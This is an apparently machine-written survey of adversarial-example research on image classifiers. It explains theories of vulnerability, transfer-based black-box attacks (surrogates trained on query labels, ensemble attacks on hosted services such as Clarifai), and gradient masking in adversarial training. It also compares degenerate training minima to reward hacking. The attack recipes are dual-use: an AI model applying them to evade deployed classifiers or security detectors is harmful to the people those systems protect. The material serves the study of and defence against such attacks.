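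Later tests weakened the strict version of the theory. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to divide the line between two inputs into the exact segments on which a network is linear. An image and its FGSM counterpart lay on different segments, and there were more bends in the FGSM direction than in random ones. This refutes the assumption that the network is exactly linear between the two images, but the network may still be close enough to linear for many small effects to add up, since a line with many slight bends can be nearly straight.

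Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also object that if the loss were linear within the budget, one FGSM step would already be the best attack, yet iterative attacks do better. Linearity explains how a small change can have a large effect, but not why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

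Researchers still have no agreed explanation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data, and tested the idea experimentally. They call a feature f useful if it is correlated with the correct label y, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if the correlation stays positive after the most harmful permitted change to the input x, and non-robust if an attacker can reverse it. The weak features in Balcan and colleagues' game are useful but non-robust, because the attacker could reverse their averages. Ordinary training rewards a network for using such features.

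To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network would assign it to the next class in a fixed order, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, every image in the new set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

If the new network had learned from the visible objects, it would have given the next class every time and scored close to zero. It scored 43.7 percent, while guessing would give 10 percent. Only the small changes could have taught it the correct classes, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images. With randomly chosen wrong labels, the score was 63.3 percent, though a little of that may have come from traces of visible features.

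This could also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data would pick up the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Adversarial examples from the original network were most likely to fool the designs that had learned most from these images.

The experiment shows that some adversarial examples carry useful patterns, but Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that all do. Researchers also disagree about how useful these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that the patterns lose most of their usefulness for models that learn without labels, which suggests that they are partly shortcuts specific to supervised training.

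Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, separate examples that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a quirk of one trained network. They compare the outputs of four other networks, identical except for their random starting weights, on an image before and after the attack. If the outputs barely change, they call the example a bug. On CIFAR-10, a sizable share of the successful examples were bugs when the allowed perturbation was very small, but most examples used such features when it was larger.

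This method assumes that adversarial examples transfer because of shared features, so it cannot prove that they do. But a separate check by Crawford and colleagues supports the distinction. They applied the small rotations, crops and colour changes used in training to two sets of adversarial images. Ordinary examples kept their wrong label 95.1 percent of the time, while examples designed not to transfer kept it 3.9 percent of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7 percent of the time.

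Crawford and colleagues also found a limit to another result from 2019. Ilyas and colleagues had used ordinary training on images that contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and the resulting classifier was fairly robust. When Crawford and colleagues tested this approach with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for adversarial training. They found that non-robust features remained in the supposedly robust images.

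### Explanations from inside the network

Other researchers look for the cause of adversarial examples in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. In normal use this interference is small, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once so that their effects on a target feature add up. The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, applied to hidden features instead of pixels.

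Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features occurred together, and more superposition generally made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, also found that superposition is enough to make synthetic models vulnerable, and they present this as a complement to explanations based on the data. The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker, because Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition in them only indirectly and could not change it to see whether robustness changed too.

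Salvatore and colleagues instead measured the range of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network was at least 90 percent confident, and estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. The estimate for a standard CIFAR-10 network was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. If a class fills almost the whole space, every image is close to it. Across 18 networks of varying robustness, the more robust ones had lower estimates, but even the best had estimates of about 250.

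The correlation does not show which is the cause. The method itself may also produce part of the result. A network that is easy to fool needs only a slight adjustment to the noise, so the final images still vary in nearly as many directions as the noise did.

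## Papernot et al. (2016) and Liu et al. (2016): attacks transferred from other models

The L-BFGS attack and FGSM both use the target model's gradient, which an attacker cannot compute directly when a company keeps an online classifier's parameters on its own servers. The attacker can instead run the same white-box attack on a surrogate model and rely on the resulting adversarial examples also fooling the target.

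The attacker still has to obtain a surrogate model. Biggio and colleagues trained theirs on PDF files from the same source as the target's, but few attackers have such a large labelled collection. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that about a hundred images are enough to start with, because the target can label the rest.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

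The attacker in this study could submit any image and see only the label the target chose. They knew what the target was for, such as reading digits, but not its architecture or training data. The attack has five steps:

1. Collect a small seed set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Submit the images to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a surrogate on the labelled images, using any architecture that suits the task.
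4. Make a new image x + λ sign(g) from each existing image x. Here g is the gradient of the surrogate's output for the label that the target gave x, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. Add the new images to the set and go back to step 2.
5. After several rounds, make adversarial examples on the surrogate and submit them to the target.

When Papernot and colleagues submitted random noise in place of the images from step 4, the surrogate failed to learn, probably because noise resembles real inputs too little. Step 4 moves realistic images in directions that change the surrogate's output quickly, so the target's labels for the resulting images help to locate the target's boundary. The surrogate can be a mediocre classifier as long as its boundary lies close to the target's.

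Each round doubles the set, so starting with 100 seed images takes 6,400 queries after six rounds. To save queries, Papernot and colleagues ran three normal rounds, which took 800, and then made new images from only 400 randomly chosen ones in each of the next three, for a total of 2,000. They also reversed the direction of the step every few rounds, since repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their valid range. The attacker makes these queries only once and can then attack any number of images, whereas Lowd and Meek's main attack ran a new search for every message.

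### Attacks on three hosted services

MetaMind, Amazon and Google offered services that automatically trained a classifier on a customer's data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training digits to each service and attacked the resulting models. They could not inspect these models, which no other customer used.

MetaMind's model was 94.97 percent accurate. Papernot and colleagues trained one surrogate from 150 MNIST test digits and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. The surrogates were only 81 and 67 percent accurate, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 84.2 and 78.7 percent of the FGSM examples made on them with ε = 0.3.

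Against Amazon and Google, they compared a neural network surrogate with a linear one, logistic regression. The table shows the share of adversarial digits that each service misclassified, again with ε = 0.3. The row for 2,000 queries includes both refinements.

| Queries | Amazon, network surrogate | Amazon, linear surrogate | Google, network surrogate | Google, linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
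| 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| 2,000 | 95.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, which would explain why a linear surrogate did so well after 800 queries. The misclassification rates include the roughly 8 percent of digits that each service misread without any attack. The perturbation is also large, slightly above the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on digits.

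The surrogate's architecture made some difference. Against a digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, attacks at ε = 0.4 succeeded 61 to 76 percent of the time when the surrogate had convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, and 43 to 54 percent of the time when it did not. The surrogate's accuracy was a poor predictor of success. In a test on traffic signs, examples from a surrogate that was 60 percent accurate transferred at least as well as those from surrogates that were 71 percent accurate.

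Papernot and colleagues also attacked a digit network that had been adversarially trained with FGSM. When training used ε = 0.15 and the attack used 0.3, examples made directly on the network fooled it 10.1 percent of the time, while examples made on a surrogate fooled it 38.5 percent of the time. An attack that works better without the target's gradients than with them is a sign of gradient masking. They saw the same pattern with defensive distillation, which flattens a network's gradients by training it on another network's output probabilities. When adversarial training used ε = 0.3, the surrogate attack at the same ε succeeded only 1.3 percent of the time. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against larger changes blocks the attack, but they tested this only with single-step examples.

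### Why chosen labels rarely transferred

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, moved from ten digits to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They used five networks: ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They took 100 photographs that all five classified correctly and gave each a target label far in meaning from the true one.

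Changes typically smaller than 2 of the 255 brightness steps fooled the network they were made on but transferred poorly, so Liu and colleagues allowed a typical change of about 23 steps. Untargeted examples then transferred well, and the other networks labelled only 5 to 39 percent of them correctly. Targeted examples produced the chosen label every time on the network they were made on but at most 4 percent of the time on any other, and larger changes did not help.

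To see why untargeted attacks transferred more easily than targeted ones, Liu and colleagues plotted the label each of five networks gave as they changed one photograph along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction at right angles to it. The region where the label was correct had a similar outline in all of them, so a change that moved the image out of this region in one network usually did so in the others. Farther from the original image, the networks gave different wrong labels. An untargeted attack succeeds with any of the 999 wrong labels, but a targeted attack needs both networks to give the same one.

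Each plot contained at most 21 labels, so most target labels did not appear in it. This helps explain why single-step targeted attacks usually failed even on the network that supplied the gradient. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that the two-class classifiers common in security lack this protection.

### Attacking several models at once

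Suppose an attacker has three binary classifiers, A, B and C, and can make either of two changes to an image. The table gives invented values for the loss on the correct label. A loss above 0.69 means the model gives the correct label a probability below one half and so misclassifies the image.

| Change | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
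| Second | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

An attacker who has only model A picks the first change, which exploits something peculiar to A and doesn't fool B or C. An attacker who averages over all three models picks the second, which fools them all. The second change is also more likely to fool a fourth model trained in a similar way, because it has worked on three models instead of one. This evidence would be much weaker if A, B and C were nearly identical.

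Liu and colleagues applied this idea to targeted attacks. For k networks and a chosen label t, they looked for an altered image x′ that would

minimise −ln(α₁p₁(x′) + … + αₖpₖ(x′)) + λd(x, x′).

Here pᵢ(x′) is the probability that network i gives to label t, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and d measures the size of the change. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues used equal weights and set λ to 0, so the size and number of the optimiser's steps limited the change instead. They attacked four networks at a time and tested the results on the fifth.

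| Network left out | Chosen label, best single-network attack | Chosen label, four-network attack | Correct label, untargeted four-network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 5% |

The targeted attack did best against the ResNets, perhaps because the four networks used to make the attack included two other ResNets each time. The targeted changes were somewhat larger than before, at about 30 brightness steps, but the untargeted ones were smaller, at about 17.

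Even on the four networks used to make the attack, its success rate at producing the chosen label ranged from 63 to 99 percent. The formula averages the networks' probabilities before computing the loss, so the loss can be low even when one network gives the chosen label a low probability. If three networks give the label a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average is 0.745 and the loss is 0.29. Averaging the four separate losses would give 1.16, leaving more loss to reduce by raising the fourth network's probability.

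Liu and colleagues then submitted adversarial images to Clarifai, a commercial classification service. They knew nothing about its model or training data, its labels differed from ImageNet's, and they did not use its answers to build a surrogate. Clarifai misclassified most of the untargeted images. Of the targeted images made on VGG-16 alone, 57 percent received labels unrelated to the photograph, and 2 percent received labels close to the chosen one. For images made on four networks together, the figures were 76 and 18 percent. Liu and colleagues judged the labels by eye.

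"Ensemble" here means a set of models that an attacker uses together to make one adversarial example. In ensemble adversarial training, a defender uses several models to make varied training examples for a single new model. A study can involve both the attack and the defence.

### How much more models help

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, compare the attacker's surrogate models to training data. A change fitted to too few models does badly on new models, just as a classifier fitted to too few examples does badly on new examples. The attacker wants a high average loss over all the models they might face, but can measure the average only on their surrogates. Yao and colleagues proved that the resulting shortfall, compared with the most transferable change possible, is at most twice the largest gap between these two averages.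 Their bound on the shortfall tightens when the attacker uses more surrogates or surrogates that depend less on one another. In tests of attacks using up to 18 small networks, adding networks consistently raised the success rate against a separate ResNet.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a different team from the one in 2016, attacked up to 64 ImageNet classifiers at once with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The success rate of targeted attacks on other classifiers followed

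success rate = α log T + C,

where T is the number of surrogates and α and C depend on the target and the chosen label. Each doubling of T therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, though this can't continue once the rate nears 100 percent. With many surrogates, a simple average of the gradients shrank towards zero because they pointed in conflicting directions, so the team used a method that favours directions the models share. One target had itself undergone ensemble adversarial training, and adding surrogates raised the success rate against it too.

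### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how much two models' weaknesses overlap. They first counted the mutually perpendicular directions in which a change of limited size fools a model. If the largest allowed step along the gradient raises the loss by five times the amount needed, a step of the same size in another direction needs only a fifth of that effect. When the loss is roughly linear, at most 5² = 25 perpendicular directions can each meet this requirement, and they showed how to construct them.

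With an ℓ2 budget of 5 on MNIST, about 0.18 per pixel, they found an average of 44 such directions on one simple network, about 25 of which also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99 percent of the time and the second 89 percent. Adversarial examples thus filled a broad region shared by the two networks instead of lying at isolated points. For two convolutional networks, they found an average of only 15 directions, of which 2 transferred, though random mixtures still fooled the second network 63 percent of the time.

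Next, they measured the distance between the models' boundaries. They moved in a straight line from a test image towards each of three points: an adversarial example, the nearest test image of another class, and a random point. Each time, they recorded how far they went before each model changed its label. For most pairs of models, in all three directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the image was to either. An attacker who goes a little past one boundary will therefore usually cross the other.

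Adversarial training barely changed this. The undefended network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction. The distance between that boundary and a second network's was 0.32 if the second network was undefended and 0.63 if it was adversarially trained. An attacker therefore needed a change of about 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27 to fool both the undefended network and an adversarially trained one, well within the budget of 5.

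The results on gradients look less consistent. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradient signs of surrogate and target agreed more often than chance on MNIST, mainly at the central pixels, where the digit is. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular to one another. Both results are compatible with transfer, because a change to an input can cross two models' decision boundaries without being the smallest change that would cross either one.

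Some attacks transfer between models without using a surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s towards the average 7, and 7s towards the average 3, using an ℓ2 budget of 4. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 98.2 to 39 percent, and that of a simple neural network from 99.3 to 43 percent. A convolutional network lost less accuracy, falling from 99.9 to 76 percent. This weakness comes from the data when a model relies on the difference between the class averages and its internal features largely preserve that direction.

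### When transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues also built a task where two accurate, vulnerable models do not share their adversarial examples. They started with a linear and a quadratic classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s. The quadratic one could also use products of pixel values. More than 60 percent of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then changed two central pixels in every image, allowing negative values, so that the two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

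The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly, since it is negative for a 3 and positive for a 7. Neither pixel is informative by itself, so the linear classifier does not use them and still relies on the shape of the digit. An attacker can fool the quadratic classifier by changing the sign of the product, and the linear one with an ordinary gradient attack, but neither change fools the other model. To fool both, the attacker has to combine the two changes. A model can therefore be vulnerable to white-box attacks and still resist transferred ones if it relies on different features from the surrogate.

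Later work has tried to identify what two models must have in common for attacks to transfer between them. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, considered networks that give the same outputs but store information differently. Suppose one network computes two internal values and subtracts the second from the first, while another stores them in the opposite order and subtracts the first from the second. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally, but adding 1 to the first internal value raises one output and lowers the other. In tests on ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, changes to the images transferred well, but changes to hidden layers rarely did.

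Stevinson and colleagues controlled how similar the internal features of toy networks were. They found that 5 percent of attacks transferred when the training data left networks free to arrange overlapping features differently, and 98 percent did when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement. The similarity that matters is in the angles between features, so rotating a whole arrangement doesn't change the best attack. These transfer rates come from synthetic data. In image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues showed only that networks with different starting weights develop similar patterns of overlap.

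Transfer also depends on the choice of surrogate. Across 36 models, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer significantly better than examples made on ordinary ones. A developer who publishes a robust model may therefore be giving attackers a better surrogate. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between detectors of faked images depended heavily on the pair and was strongly associated with shared pretraining, the general training a network receives before it learns a specific task. If few examples transfer to a detector, the surrogate may have been a poor match, so a test with one surrogate gives only weak evidence of the detector's robustness.

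## Kurakin et al. (2016): adversarial training on ImageNet and its misleading robustness

Until late 2016, researchers had tested adversarial training for image classifiers only on small images such as MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied it to ImageNet with Inception v3, a large convolutional network. The trained network was almost as accurate on attacked images as on unmodified ones. Within a year, a team that included Kurakin showed that much of this robustness was misleading, because the network had learned to make the attack fail while adversarial examples still existed close to the original images.

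### Why cost favoured single-step attacks

Adversarial training attacks the current network at every update, and each step of an attack takes a forward and a backward pass. Kurakin and colleagues trained on 50 machines for about 150,000 updates, with a batch of 32 images on each machine, and attacked half of every batch. With a single-step attack, each machine's batch takes 48 gradient computations, 16 to make the adversarial examples and 32 for training. Their iterative attack took 20 steps at the largest budget, which would raise the total to 352.

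Kurakin et al. tried training on adversarial examples generated by iterative attacks, but the network did not become robust and its accuracy on unmodified images fell significantly. They suspected that much larger networks might be necessary. Madry et al. (2017) later made iterative training work on smaller images.

For the single-step attack, they chose a variant of FGSM that later papers call Step-LL, for "least likely". FGSM raises the loss on the correct label. Step-LL instead finds the class that the network considers least probable, y_LL, and lowers the loss on that:

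x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL)).

The minus sign moves the image towards the chosen class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the least likely one is almost certainly wrong, and the attacker doesn't need to know the correct label. Any wrong answer counts as a success, even if it is not y_LL.

The iterative form repeats this in small steps, computing a new gradient each time. Each step changes every pixel by one level on the 0–255 brightness scale and keeps it within ε of its original value. This attack fools ordinary networks on more than 99 percent of images.

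### The training mixture

Inception v3 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network according to their average and spread over the current batch. Kurakin and colleagues found that each batch therefore had to contain both clean and attacked images. They minimised

[ sum of L over the clean images + λ × sum of L over the attacked images ] / (m − k + λk),

where m = 32 is the size of the batch, k = 16 is the number of attacked images and λ = 0.3 is their relative weight. The attacked images carry 4.8 of the 20.8 units of weight, or 23 percent, compared with half in the objective that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST. Each attacked image also replaced its original in the batch, whereas the MNIST training had used both.

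The number of attacked images per batch was a compromise between accuracy on unmodified images and accuracy under attack. With 4 attacked, the network was 78.3 percent accurate on unmodified images and 65.8 percent accurate under Step-LL with ε = 16. With all 32 attacked, the accuracies were 76.3 and 75.8 percent. Attacking 16 gave 77.6 and 75.4 percent, which was nearly all the protection with a smaller loss of accuracy on unmodified images.

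A network trained with one fixed ε resisted only changes of that size. Kurakin and colleagues therefore drew a new ε between 0 and 16 for each image, with small values more likely than large ones.

### Accuracy under single-step and iterative attacks

The table gives the percentage of images for which the network's top prediction was correct. Iterative FGSM uses the same small steps to raise the loss on the correct label.

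| Training and attack | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Step-LL | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Adversarial, Step-LL | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary, iterative Step-LL | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial, iterative Step-LL | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary, iterative FGSM | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
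| Adversarial, iterative FGSM | 77.4 | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

Training on Step-LL examples removed nearly all the loss of accuracy caused by Step-LL and helped against the other single-step attacks that Kurakin and colleagues tried. It gave almost no protection against iterative Step-LL, and the trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one against iterative FGSM.

Against the single-step attack Step-LL, the trained network was more accurate at ε = 8 than at ε = 2. An attacker with the larger budget can still make the smaller change, so the best possible attack cannot get weaker as the budget grows. Step-LL therefore failed to cause some errors that were possible at ε = 8.

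Adversarial training had improved accuracy on unmodified MNIST digits, but on ImageNet it lowered accuracy on unmodified images by slightly less than one percentage point. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that it discourages overfitting, which helps when training data are scarce but not when a network already has difficulty fitting a very large training set. Adding two more blocks of layers brought clean accuracy back to 78.1 percent and raised accuracy under Step-LL to between 74.4 and 75.7 percent.

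They also varied the width of the network from half to twice the usual number of filters, and measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. Among adversarially trained networks, wider ones were consistently more robust to single-step attacks, and at double width the ratio approached 1. Under iterative attacks, the ratio also tended to rise with width, though with exceptions, and it never came close to 1. The single-step figures aren't enough to determine whether a larger network has fewer adversarial examples or is only better at making a single-step attack miss them.

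### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with ordinary FGSM instead of Step-LL, the network was more accurate on attacked images (88.7 percent at ε = 8) than on clean ones (76.6 percent).

Kurakin et al. called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the change to an image in one simple, predictable step, so the change can reveal the label. Suppose the attack tends to brighten the corners of the image when the label is "cat" and darken them when it is "dog". A network trained on many attacked images with their correct labels can learn to look at the corners, and the attack then helps it classify the image. Kurakin et al. defined a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label but misclassifies one made from the same image without using that label.

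Label leaking disappeared when Kurakin et al. used Step-LL or an iterative attack. They presumed that the results of an iterative attack are too varied for the network to recognise. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues also leaked labels, but on at most 79 of the 10,000 test examples, too few for anyone to have noticed.

An attacker can use the network's own prediction in place of the true label. Kurakin and colleagues recommended this for testing, but it worked badly for training. After 90,000 updates, a network trained this way was 40.0 percent accurate under FGSM with ε = 16, compared with 72.2 percent after Step-LL training and 36.7 percent after ordinary training.

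Hiding the true label from the attack may not prevent the effect. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones even when the attack did not use true labels. The proposed explanation is that, for some small ε, the gradients before and after the attack become slightly negatively correlated. A step meant to raise the loss then lowers it, even if the perturbation carries no information about the label.

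He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, found a much more extreme case of leaking. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with FGSM, was 75.9 percent accurate on unmodified images, 99.3 percent under FGSM and 0.1 percent under PGD. To find out what such networks relied on, they gave each image a random label and applied the FGSM change computed for that label. A normal network's predictions would match the random labels less than 10 percent of the time. When a network was trained with ε = 16/255, its predictions matched more than 90 percent of the time, so they depended mostly on the change rather than the picture. With ε = 8/255, they matched about 40 percent of the time.

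In the network with 99.3 percent accuracy under FGSM, much of that accuracy depended on one of the 64 channels (sets of filter outputs) in the first layer. When He and colleagues removed that channel, accuracy under FGSM fell to 13.0 percent, while accuracy on unmodified images changed by only 0.4 points.

### The argument from poor transfer

Kurakin and colleagues' final network was trained with Step-LL, so it did not show label leaking, but it still failed against iterative attacks. They argued that this mattered less against a black-box attacker, who has to rely on transfer. To test transfer, they made adversarial examples with ε = 16 on one ImageNet network and measured how many of those that fooled it also fooled another. The four networks in the test were two copies of Inception v3, a version with a different activation function, and Inception v4.

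| Attack | Share of successful examples that fooled another network |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 47–59% |
| Iterative FGSM | 30–46% |
| Iterative Step-LL | 9–15% |

The iterative attack was the strongest in the white-box setting but transferred least, perhaps because its many small steps fit the perturbation too closely to one network's parameters. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that an adversarially trained network has "indirect robustness" against black-box attacks because iterative examples transfer poorly. Single-step examples transfer better, but the network already seemed to resist them.

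The second half of this argument had a gap, because the network had resisted single-step examples made with its own gradient, while a black-box attacker would use examples made on another network. If training had made the gradient less useful for finding adversarial examples without removing them, examples from another network could still fool it.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how this could happen. Single-step training replaces the worst-case change in the min-max objective with the result of one gradient step:

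min over θ of the average of L(θ, x_adv, y), where x_adv comes from a single-step attack on θ.

A network can achieve a low value by being robust, with a low loss everywhere within the budget. It can also do so when its loss is high in some places within the budget, but the gradient at the original image points in a direction where the loss stays low. Tramèr and colleagues call this second case a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, where a system meets its formal objective in a way that its designer did not intend.

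To see how a gradient can mislead, take an input that consists of a single number. The original is at 0, and the attacker may move it by up to 1 in either direction. The loss follows straight lines between −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1, and has these values:

| Input | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 5 |

The most harmful input is 1, with a loss of 5. However, the loss dips slightly just to the right of the original input at 0, so at 0 it rises towards the left, by 1 per unit of distance. FGSM follows this slope and moves to −1. If the slope had stayed the same, the loss there would be 1.2, but it is only 0.1. The training algorithm therefore records a very low loss on the attacked input and hardly changes the parameters.

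An attacker can avoid the dip by first taking a random half-step. If that step goes right, to 0.5, the loss there rises steeply to the right, so a half-step along the gradient reaches 1 and a loss of 5. If it goes left, to −0.5, the gradient leads back to 0 and the attack fails, but the attacker can try again.

Tramèr and colleagues turned this idea into an attack called R+FGSM. It moves every pixel up or down at random by α, computes the gradient at the new point x_r, and spends the rest of the budget on one gradient step:

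x_r = x + α × (a random sign for each pixel), then x′ = x_r + (ε − α) sign(∇L(θ, x_r, y)).

On ImageNet, they used α = ε/2 and aimed the gradient step at the least likely class, as in Step-LL. The attack still computes only one gradient, and the step along it is half as long as before.

### The evidence from Inception v3

Tramèr and colleagues tested Kurakin's adversarially trained Inception v3 with ε = 16/256. The table gives its top-1 error, the share of images for which its top prediction was wrong.

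| Attack | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| Step-LL with the network's own gradient | 26.6% |
| Step-LL examples made on Inception v4 | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 58.3% |
| Random half-step, then one gradient step | 64.8% |

Examples made on Inception v4 fooled the adversarially trained network more often than examples made on the network itself, which is a sign of gradient masking. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen a gap in the same direction on MNIST, but of less than two percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues found a much larger gap on MNIST with a convolutional network, whose error was 3.6 percent on its own FGSM examples and 18.2 percent on examples made on another network. Adding a random step before FGSM raised the error on the network's own examples to 34.1 percent.

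Adversarial training still gave some protection against transferred examples. Examples made on Inception v4 raised the error of the ordinary Inception v3 by about 22 points and that of the adversarially trained version by about 14. But the white-box test had shown a rise of less than 5 points for the adversarially trained model.

The random step also raised the error of the ordinary Inception v3, from about 70 to 80 percent, so the gradient at an unmodified image can be a poor guide there too. The effect was much larger on the adversarially trained network, whose error more than doubled. Examples made with the random step transferred less well than plain Step-LL ones. When made on Inception v4, they gave the adversarially trained network an error of 31.4 percent, so a random start mainly helps an attacker who has the target's parameters.

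Tramèr and colleagues also considered whether the network had overfitted by learning to resist only the particular changes it saw in training. If so, Step-LL examples made on it should still have fooled networks that had never seen such changes. But they were weaker against those networks too, so training had made the attack produce images that were easier to classify. On the ordinary Inception v3, examples made on the adversarially trained network caused an error of 36.4 percent, compared with 43.8 percent for examples made on Inception v4. On Inception v4, they caused an error of 31.1 percent, compared with 39.2 percent for examples made on the ordinary Inception v3.

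The MNIST network gave the right answer 43 percent of the time even when Tramèr and colleagues set ε to 1, so that the FGSM change completely replaced the original digit. In many cases, the change traced the outline of the digit, which dimmed it without making it look like another digit.

They then compared the loss that a single-step attack produced with the highest loss they could find within the budget. The single-step attack reached 19 percent of that highest loss on the ordinary Inception v3 and 7 percent on the adversarially trained one. In the one-dimensional example, FGSM reached a loss of 0.1 out of a possible 5, or 2 percent. The ratios make sense only as fractions of the highest loss, but *Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes the attack as coming "within" 19 percent of the optimum, which would normally mean that it reached at least 81 percent. On that reading, the attack would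 be closer to the best possible on the defended network than on the ordinary one, and it would be perfect on the defended MNIST networks with a reported ratio of 0 percent.

### Forms of gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's local gradients mislead attacks even though adversarial examples remain nearby. It can arise in several ways. A random forest has no useful gradient, but Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial digits made on a convolutional network transferred to a forest of 100 trees 99 percent of the time. Defensive distillation flattens the gradient, and transferred examples defeat it too.

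Adversarially trained networks fit neither description. Adversarial training raised the average size of the gradient from 0.10 to 0.17 on ImageNet and hardly changed it on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images. Along the network's own gradient, the loss rose sharply for a very short distance and then levelled off. Along another network's gradient, it rose slowly at first and then became high enough to cause an error. The network's own gradient was therefore accurate at the image but did not predict the loss at the largest allowed perturbation.

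### Watching the gradient fail during training

Later researchers observed a network switch from one kind of solution to the other midway through training. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this catastrophic overfitting and found that a different random start could prevent it at moderate budgets. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) showed that this remedy fails at larger budgets.

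In the latter study, a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at ε = 8/255 became more robust until about the 23rd pass through the data. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5 percent above the loss under FGSM, so a single step raised the loss almost as much as the iterative attack did. Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 percent to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 percent. At the same time, the gradients at an image and at random points within its perturbation budget stopped pointing in similar directions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that FGSM training fails because the network becomes highly nonlinear close to its training images, so one gradient no longer describes the loss across the whole budget.

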